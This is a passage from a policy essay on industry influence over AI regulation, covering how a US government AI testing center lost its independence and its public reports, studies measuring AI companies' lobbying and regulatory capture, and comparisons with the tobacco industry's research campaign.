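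On November 8, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to answer informally to one of its offices. This fits the October account, but no published order confirms the arrangement.

The Associated Press calls the center an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its independence was always limited, since it was under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Still, an office inside NIST had some distance from the people making AI policy. An official who has promised to keep America ahead in AI may not welcome a finding that a leading American model is unsafe, and staff who work for that official may soften the finding without being told to. An informal arrangement makes such softening harder to detect, because there may be no document for Congress to request and nobody clearly responsible.

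Some observers think the move could help, because staff close to the president might get more money and attention, and an urgent warning would reach him sooner. This is plausible, given how little the center achieved at a distance from him, but the move would help the government more than the public, which would still have no reports to read.

Company-funded evaluators cannot easily replace the center. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have promoted outside testing firms, and the companies that signed September's White House accord promised independent auditors. But a company can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it, so the firm has less protection than even Boeing's authorized representatives had on paper.

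The White House also reportedly fired Cairncross in November after a series of outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*). His departure left it unclear who would direct the center's staff or whether anyone would lift the ban on publishing.

### What the officials wanted

The White House describes these changes as coordination. In June a spokeswoman said that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer. The department's invitation to Cairncross and Kratsios partly supports this account. But the account does not explain the long gap in publication, since agencies can publish while they coordinate.

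The table sets out how well the evidence connects each step to a wish for faster deployment or other near-term economic gains.

| Step | Effect on oversight | Best-supported reason | Link to near-term economic aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Added promotion of the industry to testing | Lutnick's opposition to regulation | Clear, though the practical effect was small |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Loss of leadership | His past work for Anthropic | None shown |
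| Voluntary review, June 2026 | Companies may refuse | Trump's wish not to slow innovation | Clear |
| NSA control of which models are covered | Smaller role for the center | Security officials' wish for control | None shown |
| Halt to public reports | Loss of publication | Security concerns and rivalry between officials | None shown |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Loss of leadership | Unknown | None shown |
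| Second renaming, autumn 2026 | Little or none | Trump's view that AI had a branding problem | Indirect |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Loss of independence | Coordination, by the official account | None shown |

Trump's cancellation of the first signing is the best evidence of an economic motive, because he gave that motive himself when explaining a decision about testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, had also warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. But according to the Wall Street Journal article, Sacks objected to such testing regardless of who ran it. His objection may help explain why the review is voluntary, but it doesn't explain a preference for the NSA over the center.

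Officials who want to move fast are also not always thinking short-term. Many believe the United States must stay ahead of China, which is a long-term aim even if they exaggerate how much testing would interfere with it. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If he means it, he resembles the person in the earlier table who does not see the risk, not the official who sees it and expects to be gone when it arrives.

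The struggle for control explains more of what happened to the center itself. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models, and some of their colleagues complained that the June order gave a new group work the center was already doing. These officials took hacking seriously, and the administration was willing to delay products over it, which people who cared only about quick sales would not have done. The administration restricted Anthropic's models for 19 days and, by De Mooy's account, had OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

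The feud with Anthropic accounts for Burns's removal but not for the halt to publishing, which covered every company's models.

OpenAI's defense of the center also does not fit a simple account of industry capture. In June the company called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the center's testing. OpenAI was asking for a stronger tester of its own products, though it had its own reasons to do so. It already knew the center's staff and might have found civilian testers more predictable than security officials who could hold up a release. A respected federal tester would also support its argument for national rules in place of differing state ones.

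This case is mixed by the test suggested earlier for attacks on the capacity to investigate. The officials who weakened the center provided another way to find out how well models can hack, but they named no clear replacement for its work on biological weapons and did not replace its public reports. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the center a permanent part of NIST. That would protect it from abolition by executive order, but a president could still leave it without a director, and could keep its findings secret unless the law also required the center to publish them.

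## What research on industry influence finds

Leaded gasoline, the 737 MAX and SB 1047 attracted attention because the disputes were dramatic, so they may not show how companies usually influence policy. Several researchers have looked for patterns across many cases by interviewing experts, classifying news articles or analyzing the comments that regulators receive. They found that AI companies are deeply involved in policymaking, but they provide much less evidence on how often that involvement changes policy or whether the changes harm the public.

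### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence over academics in ten. Information management, which usually meant that companies withheld facts about their models, came up in nine. Flooding officials with more material than they could read came up in only one.

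Agenda-setting can be hard to notice. For instance, a company that publishes a voluntary safety policy also gives legislators a template for the law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they have far more facts than their opponents.

The experts worried more about weak rules than about rules that protect large companies from competition, although most did not think companies had yet captured US policy. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they may have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture.

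The counts reflect the opinions of a small, non-random sample of experts. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and some of their answers may have been prompted by a table of mechanisms they were shown. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and more than a year before Leading the Future existed. Only four experts called donations an important channel at the time, and more would probably do so now.

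### What 249 instances can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture. They tested the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories, and found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common types were attempts to shape how people talk about AI and attempts to get around existing law, including disputed interpretations of copyright and privacy rules. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest.

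These numbers don't measure how common capture is. Birhane and colleagues chose articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbyists and reporters are both unusually active at such times, so the sample doesn't represent other periods. News stories also miss private meetings, and several stories may cover the same incident.

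The method also counts attempts at influence whether or not they succeeded. An executive who says that a rule will stifle innovation may be sincere or even right, and the rule may pass anyway. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, and a comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* acknowledges that the findings establish no causal link to citizens' loss of influence. The paper's call to treat capture as an "emergency" is therefore stronger than its data can support. The list of mechanisms is still useful for deciding where to look when investigating a particular case.

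Companies can also set the agenda in congressional hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. However, a witness's employer is an imperfect guide to what the witness will say. One of the six hearings was called "Insiders' Perspectives," and insiders are sometimes a company's best-informed critics.

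### Who brings evidence to regulators

US agencies usually have to invite and consider written public comments before they make a rule. A well-funded company could overwhelm an agency by submitting large amounts of technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI companies do this.

Researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked a sample by hand, and compared groups of commenters while holding comment length constant.

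Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, while civil society groups and universities each cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their associations.

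This is good evidence against companies flooding AI regulators with research through public comments, but weaker evidence against information capture in general. A company that keeps its test results private will have few sources to cite, yet the agency may still depend on it for the facts. The experts interviewed in 2024 mentioned this kind of withholding far more often than flooding. The count also gives every citation equal weight, although one internal test result could matter more than ten articles, and some of the websites may contain serious technical reports.

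Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. A group of 38 commenters, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. A regulator who wants to guard against one-sided evidence should therefore check who produced each source, regardless of who submitted it.

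The study does not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on rulemaking in general, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length mainly so it can defend the rule in court.

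### The tobacco industry's campaign

Most comparisons between AI and older industries start with tobacco, because lawsuits forced the companies to release their private records. In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had a mass audience, reported that scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

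The following month, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes the campaign that followed. The companies said they put people's health above every other business concern and promised to cooperate with those who protected it, while internally they accepted the studies that linked smoking to cancer.

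Tobacco companies also set up a committee to pay for independent research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They favored projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

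As with leaded gasoline, the industry could delay action without faking results. It funded honest research on other questions, then cited that funding as proof of good faith. At a 1990 Mississippi trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

Litigation exposed the purpose of the research program in 1998. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette companies had violated racketeering law by running a scheme for about fifty years to deceive the public about smoking. The ruling is some of the strongest evidence of organized bad faith in the history of regulation, and it came more than half a century after the *Reader's Digest* article.

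### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies fund research on AI ethics for some of the same reasons that tobacco companies funded health research. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

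Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money distorts research whatever the donor intends. They point out that Google accepted this reasoning when it dismissed a critical group's work because Google's rival Oracle had funded the group. They don't claim that the companies set out to corrupt anyone, since no court has made the companies' internal files public, as courts did with tobacco firms.

The sponsorship figures show that researchers are exposed to industry money, but not that it changed their conclusions. Large technology companies sponsored FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years, yet it published the 2026 paper by Birhane and colleagues, which criticizes the same industry. This is slight evidence that sponsorship doesn't change what gets published. Perhaps sponsorship affects which projects researchers start more than which papers conferences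 accept, because large experiments need computing power that universities often can't afford. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the studies that were never started.

### Demands for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the argument that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI with the tobacco industry's arguments. The paper objects that companies hold much of the evidence and that some harms are hard to study before they happen. If governments refuse to require disclosure until they have proof of harm, they may never get that proof. The Kehoe rule had the same effect for leaded gasoline.

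Casper and colleagues place recent statements about AI beside older ones about tobacco and climate change and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1990, for example, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time." The resemblance is striking but proves little by itself, because the same sentence can be a pretext or a fair summary, depending on how much is known. Researchers had been counting lung cancer cases for years when a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence on tobacco, whereas most of the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed were still forecasts in 2024.

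One of their examples is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founder of a startup, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. That was a failure, since readers would have wanted to know. But the article asked for strong evidence only before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and it supported incident reporting and evaluations. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, later helped lead the California report that recommended more disclosure by developers. The two sides are closer than the comparison with tobacco suggests, because both want governments to learn more.

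Casper and colleagues are most persuasive when they distinguish rules that restrict a product from rules that require disclosure of facts about it. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a reporting requirement, because the purpose of reporting is to supply that evidence.

### Doubt about superintelligence

Doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could become a political tool in the same way. One expert in the 2024 interviews noted that industry can simply support people who already agree with it, so a company would not need to hire anyone dishonest. The doubt could also last a long time, because nobody can test a claim about a machine that does not exist.

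Many skeptics of AI risk have reasons that aren't political. Some AI researchers remember that funding collapsed when earlier predictions about the field failed, and they dislike new predictions that might fail too. Others have studied the arguments for AI risk and find them weak. The clearest sign that somebody is using skepticism politically is a set of posts on X attacking "AI doomers." The posts were apparently paid for, but most of the sponsors are still unknown.

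Warnings can be political too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that people deliberately use talk of superintelligence for political ends and that governments focus on speculative future systems. A company might well prefer a debate about machines that could escape control to one about its current use of personal data. But that motive is also hard to establish from the outside, and a warning can be correct even if it benefits the speaker.

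### Where the tobacco comparison fails

AI systems already help people write software and do research, so legislators have reason to consider what people may lose if a rule slows these systems down. Honest legislators in the tobacco debate hardly needed to weigh such a loss, because cigarettes had almost no benefits to set against the deaths they caused.

Unlike the cigarette companies, which jointly denied that smoking was dangerous, several leading AI developers warn about the dangers of AI. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development at the frontier, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules. No released record shows an AI company's leaders privately accepting that their product is deadly while publicly denying it. Such records took decades to appear for tobacco, so their absence is only mildly reassuring.

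New evidence also seems to change more minds about AI than it did among the cigarette companies, which kept up their denials for decades as the evidence against them grew. Lori Trahan and an administration that disliked testing both acted because of the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Tran and colleagues cite a study of public comments on tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters on research that had not been peer-reviewed or that came from sources with conflicts of interest. In comments on AI, by contrast, they found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in the share of cited research that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

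The comparison holds in a narrower respect, because AI companies also pay for much of the research on their own products, so they can influence which questions get answered, whether or not they intend to.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

The opposite accusation is that the largest AI companies want strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them. This is "capture" in George Stigler's older sense. Dickinson thinks the danger is greater in AI because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do.

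Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that some AI executives hoped to form a cartel under government protection. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists," after the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers who profited from them.

The worry that regulation can favor large companies makes economic sense, since a fixed cost such as a yearly audit takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Requiring a license to train or release models could hurt competition more, because a new company might wait months for permission while established ones kept selling. Licensing was also a real proposal, as OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested it for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023.

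The rules that states have passed fit the theory less well. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it burdens the companies it would protect under the theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to remove their competitors. In the 2024 interviews, only three experts discussed using regulation to limit competition. One said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs," because the cost of training already keeps small companies out.

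A milder version of the charge is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with either this motive or a sincere belief in the law. In both cases, the public may gain if careless competitors have to publish safety plans.

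Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, such as lawyers, media companies and health care providers. They might press a powerful AI agency to protect their jobs in the name of safety. This is a good argument against giving one agency broad power to approve uses of AI, but a weak one against a duty to report dangerous incidents.

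Safety advocates also spend money on politics, as Public First did in the 2026 elections. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out influence by groups other than companies, and Birhane and colleagues looked specifically for capture by industry. Their results therefore cannot show whether industry uses these methods more than its opponents do.

Accusations of regulatory capture can serve people who want no rules. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen and his firm among the critics whose accusations seem self-serving. They also cite a study of Boston, where claims that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped justify deregulating ride-hailing.

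A critic's alternative proposals can help readers judge the complaint. Someone who fears that a rule will hurt startups can ask for an exemption for small companies, or for public funding to help them comply. A critic who gets the exemption and still opposes the rule probably has another objection. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 to the end, even though the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

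### How to prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set out a standard of proof for claims of capture in a 2013 book chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. An accuser should first say what policy would have served the public and defend that view with evidence that could have proved it wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser must give evidence that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the change and that its actions plausibly caused much of it.

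Tran and colleagues stress that agreement between a rule and a company's wishes is not enough to show that lobbying influenced the rule. If an agency decides ten yes-or-no questions and the industry gets its way on seven, the agency may have already favored the industry's position on six of those seven before any lobbyist called. Lobbying could then explain at most one of the industry's wins. Drafts and dated meeting records help because they show what officials intended before and after they heard from the industry.

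None of the cross-case studies meets this standard, and most don't claim to. The interviews and news articles are evidence that companies try to influence policy, and the comments show what some of them submitted. Proving that a policy changed, and why, requires detailed study of individual decisions.

Carpenter's standard is right for an accusation, but it is hard to meet because the best evidence of intent is usually in the suspected company's files. Getting that evidence from tobacco companies took lawsuits and more than four decades. If governments waited for that kind of proof before adopting even inexpensive precautions, they would repeat the mistake of the Kehoe rule. It makes more sense to demand strong proof before calling a particular policy captured and much less before requiring officials to publish their meetings.

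### Safeguards

The strictest model for limiting industry influence is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and to do so openly. Birhane and colleagues recommend similar binding rules for contact between governments and AI companies.

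Smoking has declined in many countries that joined the treaty, but they also raised taxes and restricted advertising, so it is hard to tell how much Article 5.3's rule on meetings contributed. Copying the whole rule would also suit AI badly, because officials who want to test an unreleased model need its developer's cooperation, whereas health officials can write a cigarette tax without a tobacco company's help. The requirement to meet openly would transfer more easily than the advice to avoid meetings.

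Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Another was more hopeful and pointed to US laws on lobbying and foreign agents as examples of strictly enforced disclosure. The European Union's meeting records support the majority's doubts. Campaigners used them to count how often officials met industry, but industry's share of the meetings that members of the European Parliament reported still rose.

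Disclosure makes other checks possible. Tran and colleagues could study who supplies evidence only because agencies publish most comments, and they had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 missing ones. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak a safeguard for research, and they cite an argument for cutting most financial ties between companies and the people who study them. AI researchers would then lose a lot of funding and computing power unless governments replaced what companies now provide.

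Rules on the revolving door involve a similar trade-off. Making officials wait longer before they can join the companies they regulated would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make government jobs less attractive to people who understand AI. Agencies already struggle to hire them. Wei and colleagues suggest pairing such limits with better pay. One of their experts said that ethics offices often know too little about the industry to recognize a conflict of interest.

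Independent public expertise is probably the safeguard with the best record, although the evidence is historical. With leaded gasoline, the national blood survey and Clair Patterson's measurements undercut the industry's claims, and neither needed the companies' permission. Similar work on AI would require a public body with its own computing power, legal access to models before release, and staff who take no money from developers.

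Such a body would also need the right to publish. The US testing center's expertise stopped helping the public and Congress once officials halted its reports. A law could require the center to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date, with only the dangerous technical details removed.
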